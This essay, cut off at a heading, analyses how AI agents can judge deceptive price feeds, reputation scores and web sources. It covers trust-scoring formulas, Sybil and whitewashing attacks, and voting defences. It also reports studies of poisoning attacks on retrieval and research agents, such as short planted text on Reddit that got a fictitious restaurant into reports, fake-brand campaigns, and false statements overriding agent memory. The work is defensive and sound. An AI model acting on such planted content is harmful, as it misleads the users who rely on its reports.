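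The agent's decision is less sensitive to the starting odds than its probability estimate is. Suppose the agent is about to place another large order, a wrong price would cost it $2,000, and a written quotation costs $100 and always reveals an error. By the plain count, the next price has a 4.7% chance of being wrong, for an expected loss of $93, so the agent would skip the quotation. If it reasons about kinds of source, the expected loss is $983 with starting odds of 9.9 to 1, $856 with 99 to 1 and $387 with 990 to 1, so it should get the quotation in all three cases. The starting odds would have to exceed about 8,400 to 1 for skipping it to make sense.

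This reply has limits. If two of the guesses are each ten times too harsh on the feed, the probability that it is honest after the error is really about 95%, and the quotation is no longer worth $100. Bad luck will also put some honest feeds under suspicion. With a 0.2% chance of a self-serving error on each answer, about 18% of honest feeds will make at least one in 100 answers. An agent that dropped every such feed would be too suspicious. Getting a quotation before each large order costs much less than dropping the feed, and the agent can keep using the feed for cheap parts, on which even a strategic feed has so far had no reason to lie.

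The agent can also replace some of the guesses with evidence. It can find out who pays the feed and check whom its past errors helped. If an honest feed's errors are equally likely to help or hurt the supplier that pays it, the chance that six errors all help is 1 in 64. One agent may never catch six errors from the same feed, but many agents sharing their records could.

Leaving out a possible explanation may do more harm than getting a prior wrong. The calculation so far includes only sound, honest feeds and strategic ones. Suppose that for every 99 sound feeds and one strategic feed there are also five honest feeds with stale data, which are wrong 5% of the time, and that the motor cost $84 until last week. A stale feed that got the motor's price wrong would then be certain to quote $84. Including stale feeds lowers the chance that the feed is strategic from 85% to 41% and makes stale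 data the most likely explanation, at 52%.

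## The case for making deception unprofitable

So far the agent has tried to work out whether the price feed is honest, stale or strategic, without considering how its own behaviour might affect the answer. The operator of a strategic feed can study the agent, learn how much trust a lie would lose them and how quickly they would regain it, and calculate which lies are worth telling. Economists therefore judge a rule for revising trust partly by the behaviour it encourages.

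### Nine correct answers for each lie

Suppose the agent counts errors and buys without checking whenever a feed's trust score is at least 0.9. It learns from later invoices whether each price was right. With s correct answers and f wrong ones, the feed keeps the agent's trust as long as

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2) ≥ 0.9, which simplifies to s ≥ 8 + 9f

A new feed needs eight correct answers to qualify and nine more to make up for each lie. If a correct quote on a box of screws costs the operator a cent to supply, and a false quote on a large order of motors brings in $200, the operator spends only nine cents to make up for a lie that earned $200.

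The operator can also build a record of correct answers before giving false ones. After 40 correct answers, the feed can give four false ones in a row before the agent stops relying on it, because the score is still 0.911 after the third. After 98, it can give eleven. This is the simplest form of the build-up-then-betray attack, and there is now a benchmark of tools that turn harmful after gaining an agent's trust.

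With a forgetting factor of 0.9, one lie takes the feed's score below 0.9 no matter how long its record is, and the feed then needs 16 or 17 correct answers to recover. This raises the cost of the $200 lie from nine cents to about 17 cents. That is still far too low, because the penalty is measured in correct answers and doesn't depend on what the lie is worth.

### Why an enemy tells the truth at first

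*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) works out how a deceiver should behave towards someone who suspects deception. An adviser has information that a decision-maker needs for a series of decisions, some more important than others. The adviser may be a friend, who wants what the decision-maker wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The decision-maker learns after each decision whether the advice was true, and can tell friend from enemy only by this record. Because a friend never lies, a single lie exposes an enemy for good, so the enemy can deceive only once and has to choose when.

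A simplified version with two orders shows how the enemy chooses. For each order, the feed recommends one of two suppliers. The agent gains the amount at stake if it follows a true recommendation and loses that amount if it follows a false one. An enemy gains whatever the agent loses, and vice versa. If the agent ignores the feed, neither gains anything. Suppose the agent thinks the feed is probably a friend, so it follows the recommendations until it catches a lie.

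On the second order, the enemy has no future to protect, so it lies and gains the second stake. On the first order, it can lie and gain the first stake, but the agent will then ignore it. If it tells the truth instead, it loses the first stake but can still win the second. Waiting pays if

second stake − first stake > first stake

or, in other words, if the second stake is more than twice the first. With stakes of $100 and $1,000, an enemy that waits makes $900 and one that lies immediately makes $100. With stakes of $100 and $150, waiting makes only $50, so the enemy lies on the first order. The same threshold applies to a longer series. If each stake is more than double the one before, the enemy does best to wait for the last order. If each is less than double, it does best to lie on the first.

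The enemy's choice is harder when the agent is suspicious from the start. Say the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that the feed is a friend, and the stakes are $100 on the first order and $1,000 on the second. If enemies always told the truth on the first order, the agent would learn nothing from a correct answer and would ignore the second recommendation. But an enemy would do better to tell the truth if enemies always lied on the first order, because a correct answer would then prove that the feed was a friend. So the enemy tells the truth on the first order two-thirds of the time. A correct answer then raises the probability of a friend to exactly 50%, because a third of enemies would have lied, and the agent follows the second recommendation one time in five. At those rates, neither side can gain by changing its strategy.

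An agent that was certain a source was an enemy would ignore all its recommendations, so the enemy would have no reason to build a reputation. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, found that a small amount of uncertainty about a player's payoffs can make reputation worth building, even in a game with a known end.

In Sobel's account, an adviser gains credibility by giving information that is both accurate and valuable, so true answers about boxes of screws add little. This suggests that the purchasing agent should raise the stakes gradually, by less than double each time, so that an enemy has no reason to wait and reveals itself on a small order. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, found that stakes rise over time in a related game when the potential conflict of interest is large. In that game, however, the decision-maker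 knows how far the two sides' interests conflict and the adviser does not.

Starting with small orders works less well against a feed whose operator only wants profit. If the operator also earns a commission on orders based on honest data, it loses nothing by telling the truth and can wait to lie until the largest order, however slowly the stakes rise. The agent then has to make sure that the operator would lose more by lying than it would gain.

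### Raising the cost of betrayal

A lie pays if the gain exceeds the chance of getting caught multiplied by the loss that follows. Suppose the feed earns $2 an order and expects 100 more orders from the agent, so it would lose $200 if the agent left. If the agent catches half of all lies, the expected loss from each lie is $100. The feed would then profit from a lie that brings in $500 but not from one that brings in $50.

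One way to increase the loss is to make trust slow to rise and fast to fall. This is a response to sources that alternate between building up trust and exploiting it. Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005), in *TrustGuard*, designed such a score for peer-to-peer networks, in which computers deal with each other directly. Their system divides time into intervals and calculates trust in each interval i as

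trust[i] = α × R[i] + β × H[i] + γ × D[i]

R is the source's average rating in the current interval. H is a weighted average of its ratings over a fixed number of earlier intervals. D is R − H, so it is negative when the source has suddenly become worse. α, β and γ are weights. Srivatsa and colleagues recommend setting γ above β for declines and below β for improvements.

Suppose α is 0.2, β is 0.8, and γ is 1 for declines and 0.05 for improvements. If a feed with a perfect history gets half its prices wrong in the latest interval, trust in it falls from 1 to 0.4. If a feed with a history of 0.5 has a perfect interval, trust in it rises only from 0.5 to 0.625.

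Srivatsa and colleagues tested the design in a simulated network of about 1,024 computers. They measured how far an attacker's honesty exceeded its trust score on average. This gap is large when the attacker has to do a lot of honest work before anyone trusts it. For attackers that switched between good and bad behaviour every ten intervals, the gaps were in the ratio 0.63 : 1 : 3.02 when the design had a memory of 5, 10 and 15 intervals. Without the safeguards, the gap was close to zero.

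These ratios are better evidence for a long memory than for a fast fall in trust. The runs with memories of 5 and 15 intervals set γ at only 0.2 for declines, well below β and contrary to the advice given with the design. At that setting, trust in the feed with the perfect history would have fallen only to 0.8. An attacker who knows the length of a fixed memory can also time bad behaviour so that each episode is soon forgotten. To counter this, Srivatsa and colleagues store older intervals in less and less detail, so that eight numbers cover 256 intervals.

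The penalty also has to come quickly. In *TrustGuard*, a referee settles disputes between computers but is sometimes offline. When it was offline for a period equal to 30% of the memory, the attackers' cost fell by about a third. The purchasing agent has a similar problem if invoices arrive weeks after the orders, because it can receive several lies from the feed before the first one counts against the feed.

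Weighting each answer by its stakes prevents a source from building credibility with trivial answers. With these weights, the threshold of 0.9 requires correct quotes on $9 of orders for every $1 of orders with deceptive quotes, so the feed would need 900 correct quotes on $5 parts to make up for one deceptive quote on a $500 order. *PeerTrust*, a system described in *Reputation Management Systems for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, similarly distinguishes critical transactions from minor ones.

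Neither measure deters a source that plans to disappear after one large lie. To deter it, the agent can demand a deposit that the source forfeits on proof of deceit. If a lie would bring in $200 and the agent catches one lie in four, the deposit has to be at least $800. But deceit is hard to prove. If the agent instead took the deposit for every error it caught, an honest feed that errs on 2% of its answers would, at the same catch rate, forfeit five deposits, or $4,000, in every 1,000 answers. It would probably stop serving the agent.

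### Starting again under a new name

All these penalties work only if the source keeps its name. Whitewashing means dropping a damaged identity and returning under a new one, and plain counting encourages it. A feed that keeps its name needs nine more correct answers for each lie, but a new feed needs only eight to qualify. An operator who can change names for free therefore gains by doing so after every lie. In general, an agent can't impose a penalty worse than having to start again.

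Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied how much this limits cooperation. In their model, players from a large population meet in random pairs. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player loses 1 and the other gets 2. Everyone can see the record attached to each name, but new players replace some of the old ones after each round, so a player who has changed names looks like a genuine newcomer.

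When names are permanent, players can sustain cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. A cheat can escape this punishment if players are free to change their names. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers cooperate with established players even though those players sometimes exploit them. Established players then have something to lose by taking a new name.

The dues are a net loss, because an established player who exploits a newcomer gains 1 while the newcomer loses 2. If 10% of players leave each round and mistakes are rare, the average payoff is about 0.95 instead of 1. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does substantially better. Honest newcomers have to face some distrust, because without it cheats would return as newcomers.

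For the purchasing agent, this means starting a new feed on small orders or checking the feed's answers at first, even if most new feeds are honest. Friedman and Resnick found such gradual starts less efficient than direct transfers from newcomers to established players. But an agent can't easily collect such transfers from a web page, and a small first order at least limits the agent's loss.

An entry fee would replace the dues with a payment and, unlike a deposit, would not require an authority to rule on who cheated. But a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may exclude honest newcomers who are poor.

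Friedman and Resnick's preferred alternative is an identifier that each person can get only once in each community. An intermediary checks who is applying, then signs the new identifier without seeing it, as if signing the outside of a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The intermediary knows that the person has an identifier but not which one, so the person stays anonymous but can't start again under a new one. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* proposes related cryptography that would let AI agents prove they meet a condition without revealing who they are.

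### Thousands of names at once

When names are easy to create, one person can also mount a Sybil attack, creating many identities that praise each other or slander an honest competitor. If the purchasing agent relies on other agents' ratings of the price feed, a thousand good ratings may all come from the feed's operator.

In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003) proposed a way to weight ratings in file-sharing networks. EigenTrust gives each peer a single trust value for the whole network and gives more weight to ratings from trusted peers. The calculation can be pictured as a walk through the network in which each step leads to a peer that the current peer rates well. A peer's trust value is the proportion of time the walker spends there.

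A group of Sybils that rate only each other would trap the walker once it arrived. EigenTrust therefore sends the walker back, with some fixed probability at each step, to one of a few peers that everyone trusts in advance. Suppose honest peers' ratings lead the walker into the group on 1% of steps. If the walker never jumped back, the group would eventually get all the trust in the network. With a 10% chance of jumping back, the group would get about 8%. That share depends on how many honest peers the Sybils can persuade to rate them well, not on how many Sybils the group contains.

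Srivatsa and colleagues object that peers trusted in advance may not be available. A purchasing agent might use the manufacturers' own websites as its trusted sources, but an open market of AI agents has no obvious equivalent. *TrustGuard* instead has each computer give more weight to raters whose past ratings resemble its own. This remained effective in simulations against large groups of colluding raters, though a new computer has few ratings to compare.

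*ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for registering AI agents on blockchains (public ledgers that many computers maintain together), shows what can happen when a registry leaves the problem to its users. The first draft (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) had separate registries for agents' identities, feedback about them and independent checks of their work. An agent that accepted a task had to authorise the client to leave feedback. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, kept this rule but acknowledged that Sybil attacks were still possible, and expected others to build systems for rating the raters.

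The version that went live in January 2026 dropped the authorisation. Its only restriction is that an agent's registered owner or operator can't rate it, and the owner can get around this by using a new account. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined more than 150,000 pieces of feedback on three blockchains up to May 2026:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
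|---|---|---|---|
| Raters flagged as likely Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing those raters | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing an agent's score past 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The flags mean that the accounts' first funds can be traced to a common source, which is suggestive but not conclusive, since one company might fund accounts for many genuine users. The low cost of manipulation is harder to dispute. On Base, the median agent had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times what it cost to manipulate a score. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain included no evidence that the rater had ever dealt with the agent. The registry also accepts extreme numbers, so a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced the most-rated agent's average, based on 1,552 ratings, from 99.9 to zero.

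Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians instead of averages, requiring proof of a real transaction and limiting the total influence of accounts with the same funder. They also want the cost of influencing a score to rise with the value that depends on that score. Proof of payment alone would not be enough, because an operator can pay itself from another account and lose only the transaction fee.

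Other proposals would attach money or lasting penalties to identities. *ERC-8259*, a draft for another agent registry, lists forfeitable deposits and limits on how fast a reputation can change among its possible defences. In *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, an agent can link its identities on several blockchains, and a penalty received on one stays with the agent even if it removes the link. An agent therefore can't escape a penalty by relinking, but it apparently can by abandoning the whole identity. A contributor to the *ERC-8004* discussion thread opposed building a single deposit scheme into the standard, arguing that it would not suit the wide range of uses and that a deposit's security depends on how it combines with payments, verification and disputes.

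Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, limit the money at risk instead of trying to identify the Sybils. Each agent extends trust, as a fixed dollar allowance, to others it has dealt with. A payment goes through only if a chain of these allowances connects the buyer to the seller. The payment ties up the allowances along the chain. Good feedback releases them, and bad feedback uses them up.

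If honest agents have extended only two allowances of $10 to a group of Sybils, the group can take at most $20 from them, even if its members extend each other thousands of dollars. In tests with up to 10,000 Sybils, losses stayed within the limit. Like EigenTrust, the system starts from a few participants that everyone trusts, and a new seller pays a fee to one of them for its first allowance. A seller can still earn larger allowances through honest work and then betray the buyers, but the allowances cap in advance how much it can take.

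### When forgiveness pays

Harsh penalties also fall on honest sources, because every source makes mistakes and the agent sometimes flags correct answers. Friedman and Resnick show that threatening to end all cooperation forever after a single defection works perfectly when nobody makes mistakes. With any fixed rate of mistakes, however, the first one ends all cooperation, and the long-run average payoff is zero. If players have permanent names and punish only the offender, for only one round, a 1% mistake rate still leaves an average payoff of at least 0.98.

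Economists call this a problem of imperfect monitoring: the agent sees a noisy sign of what the source did, not the act itself. Suppose the agent stops using the feed for T orders after each flag and then trusts it again. The feed earns v per order, and after each order there is a probability δ that the relationship continues. The agent flags an honest answer with probability e and a lie with probability d. The value of the agent's trust to an honest feed is then

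V = v / (1 − δ + δ × e × (1 − δ^T))

Lying raises the chance of a suspension from e to d, so it doesn't pay if

gain from the lie < (d − e) × δ × (1 − δ^T) × V

The table assumes the feed earns $2 an order, the relationship has a 1% chance of ending after each order, and the agent catches half of all lies. It compares an agent that flags 2% of honest answers with one that flags 0.2%.

| Suspension after a flag | Largest lie deterred, 2% flagged | Orders an honest feed serves | Largest lie deterred, 0.2% flagged | Orders an honest feed serves |
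|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 orders | $8 | 83% | $9 | 98% |
| 45 orders | $20 | 53% | $33 | 92% |
| 100 orders | $27 | 33% | $56 | 83% |
| Permanent | $32 | 0% in the long run | $82 | 0% in the long run |

An agent does better to forgive a source whenever a temporary suspension is enough to make lying unprofitable. If a lie could earn the source at most $8, a suspension of ten orders is enough, and a longer one would only deprive the agent of a good feed. If a lie could earn $500, even permanent exclusion wouldn't deter it, so the agent needs to take a deposit from the source or check the answer before buying.

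A suspension of the same length deters lying more when the agent makes fewer mistaken flags. An honest feed that is seldom suspended by mistake keeps more of its business, so it has more to lose by lying. An agent that rechecks a flag before acting on it may therefore be able to deter larger lies with shorter suspensions.

Waiting for several flags before suspending a feed suits small orders, where a couple of lies do little damage. It protects honest feeds but lets a deceiver tell some lies without penalty. If the agent suspends a feed only after four or more flags in a batch of 50 answers, an honest feed with a 2% flag rate will be suspended in about 1.8% of batches.

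The source also has to know about the penalty to be deterred by it, but an agent that publishes every detail of its rule helps attackers time their lies. A reasonable compromise is to announce the penalties and the rate of checking but choose at random which answers to check.

Distrust cannot deter deception on many web pages. A page's author will usually never learn that one agent has stopped reading it, and may not care if they do. An attacker who creates a page for a single deception doesn't need the agent to return. Distrusting such pages can still protect the agent from further errors, but how long the distrust lasts should depend on how likely the page is to be wrong again, because no penalty will change what the page says.

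## The case for capping each source's influence

An agent can limit the harm a source can do even when it can't deter the source from lying. If the agent bases a decision on ten price feeds and no single feed can settle it, the agent has less need to know why one of them was wrong. Online learning has a rule of this kind whose guarantee holds even if all but one of the sources are lying.

### Halving the weight of a source that errs

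Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, consider a learner who answers a series of yes-or-no questions using advice from several sources and finds out the right answer after each one. Suppose the purchasing agent asks ten feeds whether a part costs more than some limit, and later sees the invoice. Each feed starts with a weight of 1. The agent adds up the weights for "yes" and for "no" and goes with the larger total. When the invoice arrives, the agent multiplies the weight of every feed that was wrong by β, a fixed number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, a feed that has made three errors has a weight of 1/8.

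If there are N sources and the best of them makes m errors, the agent's own mistakes can't exceed

(ln N + m × ln(1/β)) / ln(2/(1 + β))

With ten feeds, β = 0.5 and five errors by the best feed, the bound is 20.05, so the agent makes at most 20 mistakes.

Whenever the agent is wrong, feeds with at least half the total weight were wrong too. Those feeds lose half their weight, so the total falls by at least a quarter. It started at 10, so after 20 mistakes it is at most 10 × 0.75^20, or 0.0317. A 21st mistake would bring it down to at most 0.0238. But the best feed has made only five errors and still has a weight of 1/32, or 0.03125. The total can't be smaller than one feed's weight, so the agent can't have made more than 20 mistakes.

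The argument holds whether the other nine feeds are merely careless or all run by one attacker. Adding more of them does little harm, because the bound grows only with the logarithm of N. With 10,000 feeds, 9,999 of them run by the same attacker, the bound is 44. The rule is therefore a partial defence against Sybil attacks, provided that all the feeds are present from the start. If every newcomer enters with a weight of 1, the attacker can keep sending replacements.

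Setting β to 0 means dropping a source at its first error. If one of the ten feeds is perfect, the agent then makes at most three mistakes, but if every feed errs at least once, it ends up with no feeds. With β = 0.9, a source keeps 90% of its weight after each error, which raises the bound in the example from 20 mistakes to 55.

Under the beta score, a feed could make up for a lie with nine correct, low-stakes quotes. Here correct answers never restore lost weight, but a feed's share of the total can still grow as other feeds err. Once the other nine feeds have made four errors each, a feed with a perfect record holds 64% of the weight, enough to decide every question by itself. If it then lies on the largest order of the year, its share falls to 47% and the other feeds can together outvote it, but the agent has already placed the order.

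The guarantee limits how many mistakes the agent makes, but not how much harm any one of them does. For large orders, the agent would need a literal cap on each feed's share of the vote, such as 30%. The drawback is that several mediocre feeds can then overrule an excellent one.

### When the best source changes

A feed that has made 20 errors has a weight of about one millionth. If its operator repairs it just as the agent's favourite feed breaks down, the favourite has to make 20 errors before the two are level. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, dealt with this problem through a method called fixed share. After each update, every source gives up a fraction α of its weight, and the agent divides the proceeds equally among all of them. In terms of shares of the total weight:

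new share = (1 − α) × old share + α / N

With ten feeds and α = 0.01, no feed's share can fall below 0.1%. The repaired feed then catches up after the old favourite makes about nine errors. *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (Koolen and van Erven, 2010) interprets α as the probability the agent assigns, at every step, that the past record has stopped mattering and that it should start again from the initial weights.

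This is similar to the forgetting factor, and the agent has the same trouble choosing a value for α. If α is too low, the agent is slow to notice when a source has been fixed. At α = 0.2, even a feed that is always wrong keeps at least 2% of the vote.

Both methods also require the agent to learn the right answer after each question. A buyer with invoices usually learns it, but an agent that reads a web page once to write a report usually doesn't, and it may never see that page again. Researchers who study web search have therefore tried to limit each document's influence within a single answer.

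### One planted page among ten

In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a search program finds documents relevant to a question and a language model answers from them. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) summarises a 2024 attack called PoisonedRAG, in which a small number of malicious texts in the document collection could make a system give the attacker's chosen answers to particular questions.

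A defence from the same year, RobustRAG, had the model read each document separately and then combined the keywords from the separate answers, so that one planted document had roughly one vote. This works only if most of the retrieved documents are sound. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, weighted the votes instead. Their system, RA-RAG, sets the weights without anyone checking facts by hand. It starts with equal weights and takes a vote on a set of test questions. It then scores each source by how often the source agrees with the winning answers, turns the scores into new weights, and votes again until the weights settle.

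In one example, two sources dated a television series' return to November 2018 and a third dated it to November 2017. RA-RAG correctly chose 2017 because it had estimated the third source's reliability at 0.89 and the other two at 0.26 and 0.32. Its estimates for two politicians and a social media account were also close to the results of fact-checking, at 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66 against 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74. But the estimates are fixed in advance, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable account could be hacked and start spreading falsehoods before the next update. The method is also partly circular. If most sources repeat the same falsehoods from the start, they will win the first vote and then appear reliable because they agree with its result.

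*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) answers a question using only the largest set of documents that don't contradict one another. To find that set, a language model first answers the question from each document alone, and a second model compares every pair of answers and marks the pairs that conflict. If two sets are equally large, the system prefers the one with the higher-ranked search results. For example, if five documents are numbered by search rank and the largest consistent sets are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}, it chooses {1, 2, 3}.

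If the second model never made a mistake, this procedure would keep exactly the honest documents whenever they were in the majority. For a model that sometimes errs, Shen and colleagues prove only that if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and the error rates are low enough, the chance of keeping a bad document shrinks towards zero as the number of documents grows.

They tested the system with ten documents per question and attacked one of them, either the first search result or the last. The table shows the results with GPT-4o-mini, giving the percentage of factual questions answered correctly and a score out of 100 for short biographies.

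| | Questions, no attack | Top result attacked | Last result attacked | Biographies, no attack | Top result attacked | Last result attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

RobustRAG resists the attack, but when there is no attack it loses 6 points on the questions and 20 on the biographies, because keywords capture little of a document's content. ReliabilityRAG loses less than a point on either task. It is weakest against an attack on the top result, where its preference for high-ranked pages can help the attacker. The attacks in the table planted instructions for the model to follow, but Shen and colleagues report similar trends with false statements of fact. ReliabilityRAG also requires a separate model call for each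 document and up to 45 comparisons for ten documents.

An approach that takes less work is to trust some kinds of source more than others before reading anything. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiplied each document's relevance to the question by a fixed number for its type, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work down to 0.30 for AI-generated text. They tested this on ten health questions and 120 documents, ten of which they had written to mislead. The share of relevant documents among the top five results rose from 48% to 72%. The share of misleading ones fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose for two of the questions, probably because the low multipliers also pushed down honest blogs and forum posts that had been competing with the misleading documents for the remaining places.

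The labels are also easy to abuse. User-written pages get a weight of 0.40, so a forum post with a relevance of 0.9 scores 0.36 under its true label, but it scores 0.86 if it is mislabeled as peer-reviewed. The test covered only which documents the search returned, so the effect on the final answers is unknown.

### When there is nobody to outvote the liar

Research agents run dozens of searches and combine the results into a report, but Zhang and colleagues found that the searches often lead back to the same sources. Running more searches may therefore do little to dilute the influence of any one page. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. Across 176 questions, pages that the public can write or edit made up 17–23% of what three open-source agents retrieved.

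To test what an attacker could do with such a page, Zhang and colleagues altered search results before they reached the agent, without changing the live web. In one case, they added a 12-word recommendation for a fictitious Mexican restaurant to the preview of a Reddit post about food in Austin. The agent's report then called the restaurant "highly recommended" and cited the post. Across a range of topics, adding as few as 13 words to a single page got the attacker's product into 38–51% of reports when the search returned the altered preview. When the agents read whole Reddit threads, the rate was still 30–53%, although the planted text made up at most 4% of the thread.

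Removing all user-written pages stopped the attack but made the reports worse. The results may not carry over fully to commercial products. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such attacks, notes that Zhang and colleagues examined only which pages OpenAI's and Google's research agents retrieve and cite, and did not attack the agents end to end.

Voting is little help here because a question about good restaurants has many right answers. Shen and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the attacker's answer will conflict with the honest ones, but a page that recommends a fictitious restaurant doesn't contradict the other pages. The agent could require at least two pages to mention a restaurant, but that would exclude every restaurant mentioned on only one page, whether fake or real.

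The same weakness appears wherever evidence is scarce. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), which tested false write-ups on AI agents that look for security holes, concludes that an attacker needs only one plausible document if there is little else on the subject. The purchasing agent could face this problem with an obsolete part that only one website lists. Capping that site's influence would in effect leave the agent with no price, so it has to find other evidence or accept the risk of relying on the site.

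### A ceiling on what the agent believes

Many agents store what they read and reuse it, so a planted statement can affect later tasks. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) tested a memory that keeps a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as which database a software project uses. The memory updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. It assumes that each incoming statement gives the true value with probability r, the statement's reliability, and divides the remaining 1 − r among the other possible values.

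In a simulation with conflicting statements and no language model, the Bayesian memory did worse than a memory that simply kept the latest statement when every statement had the same reliability. It scored 67.1 out of 100 for naming the current value, against 73.5 for keeping the latest. When Singh supplied reliabilities that reflected how trustworthy each source really was, the Bayesian memory scored 100, against 74.3. So the updating rule is valuable if the agent knows how reliable each source is, but a real agent can only estimate that.

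One way to get an estimate is from the wording. Singh's system gave "maybe" and "I think" low reliability and "confirmed" a high one. An attacker can choose the wording, though, and false statements in a confident style received an average reliability of 0.96. Singh therefore added a ceiling based on provenance, meaning the channel through which the statement arrived:

reliability = the lower of (provenance, wording)

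The ceiling for web pages limits the score of even a confident statement from an unknown page, though a hesitant statement from a trusted tool still gets a low score. With that ceiling at 0.2, a belief based on four trusted statements survived 50 false ones. Ten false statements were enough to win a simple majority vote, and the first one replaced the belief in a memory that kept the latest statement.

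The level of the ceiling determines whether repetition can overturn a well-supported belief. Suppose there are two possible databases and four trusted statements, each with a reliability of 0.9, name the right one. The odds in its favour are 9^4, or 6,561 to 1. Each false statement with a reliability of 0.6 multiplies the odds of the wrong database by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so 22 repetitions overturn the belief. At 0.5 the multiplier is 1, so repetition has no effect. This fits Singh's simulation, in which the defence held for any number of false statements at 0.5 or below and failed above about 0.55.

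When reliability is below 0.5, the formula treats each statement as evidence against its own claim. At 0.2, for example, the multiplier is 1/4. An attacker who understood this could post seven web pages naming the right database and persuade the agent that that database was wrong. Ignoring such statements would be safer. The safe ceiling on reliability also depends on how many values are possible. With ten databases instead of two, a reliability of 0.2 gives a multiplier of 2.25, so enough false statements would eventually persuade the agent.

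Two further problems are harder to fix by choosing a better ceiling. If a trusted tool reads the false statement on the web and passes it to the agent, the statement gets the tool's high ceiling, and in Singh's test the attack then succeeded every time. To prevent this, the agent would have to trace each statement back to its origin through every tool that handled it. Singh tested the effect of such tracing but didn't build a system that does it. The ceiling also blocks honest corrections. When true updates arrived through a channel with a ceiling of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%.

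### Five pages that agree

A vote counts each page as separate evidence, and so does Bayes' rule in the simple form above. On the web, one page has often copied another. Suppose five pages list the electric motor at $84 and two list it at $97. The agent considers the two prices equally likely beforehand and expects any page to be right 80% of the time, so each page multiplies the odds of its price by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If all seven pages are independent, the odds in favour of $84 are

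4^5 / 4^2 = 64 to 1

Now suppose the five pages all took their price from the same distributor's catalogue. Together they are one piece of evidence, and the odds become

4^1 / 4^2 = 1 to 4

The probability that the motor costs $84 drops from 98% to 20%, although no page has changed.

In 2009, Dong, Berti-Équille and Srivastava proposed detecting copying between databases by looking for shared mistakes. If independent sources would seldom both make the same error, sharing it suggests a common origin, as with the misspelling "die heart" in Kadia's case.

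Suppose two feeds each err 2% of the time, and any part has ten equally likely wrong prices. If the feeds work independently, the chance that both give the same wrong price is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.00004. If one always copies the other, the chance is 0.02, 500 times as high. A shared correct price is only 1.02 times as likely under copying, so 40 of them in a row multiply the odds of copying by only 2.2.

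The test is weaker when an error has an obvious cause. If $84 was last week's price, two independent feeds may both have been slow to update. The test also needs a history of answers to compare, which a batch of new web pages doesn't have.

Attackers can exploit this. In March 2026, a television investigation in China invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake reviews, rankings and testimonials for it online. Several chatbots then recommended it. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case and tests ten agents on a similar trick, using 72,039 real web pages and 770 planted pages that promoted made-up brands. In the mildest version, the planted pages only praised a brand. In the strongest, they also carried ratings, certifications and user feedback that seemed to back each other up.

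As the apparent support grew, the agents became worse at recognising that the evidence was unreliable, with their average score for this falling from 1.02 to 0.33 out of 2. A warning in the agents' instructions helped Kimi-K3 more than GPT-5.6-sol. In the strongest version, the warning cut the share of cases in which Kimi-K3 recommended the fake brand after seeing it from 36% to 19%. For GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell only from 47% to 43%.

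The warning also made every model's answers less useful and raised token use by about 25% on average. The warned agents looked up independent evidence in about 17% of cases, whether the planted support was weak or strong. Yet they recommended the fake brand in 29% of cases in the mildest version and 39% in the strongest. Bi and colleagues therefore conclude that a drop in checking doesn't explain the difference.

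Language models can be dependent too, since their errors often coincide. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, use a rough formula for how many independent voters a group is worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two members. Five pages that copy the same catalogue have a ρ of 1 and count as one page. Nee and colleagues compared seven language models on 555 multiple-choice questions and found a ρ of 0.285, which makes the seven equivalent to about 2.6 independent models. An agent that has several models read the same planted page therefore gets fewer independent opinions than it has models.

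In the same comparison, the best model alone answered 95.3% of the questions correctly. Counting each model's vote equally and taking the most common answer among all seven gave the right answer 88.6% of the time. When Nee and colleagues weighted each model's vote by its past accuracy, the group reached 96.2%, slightly better than the best model alone. To set those weights, they needed questions whose answers they already knew.

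## The case for checking claims whatever the source's record

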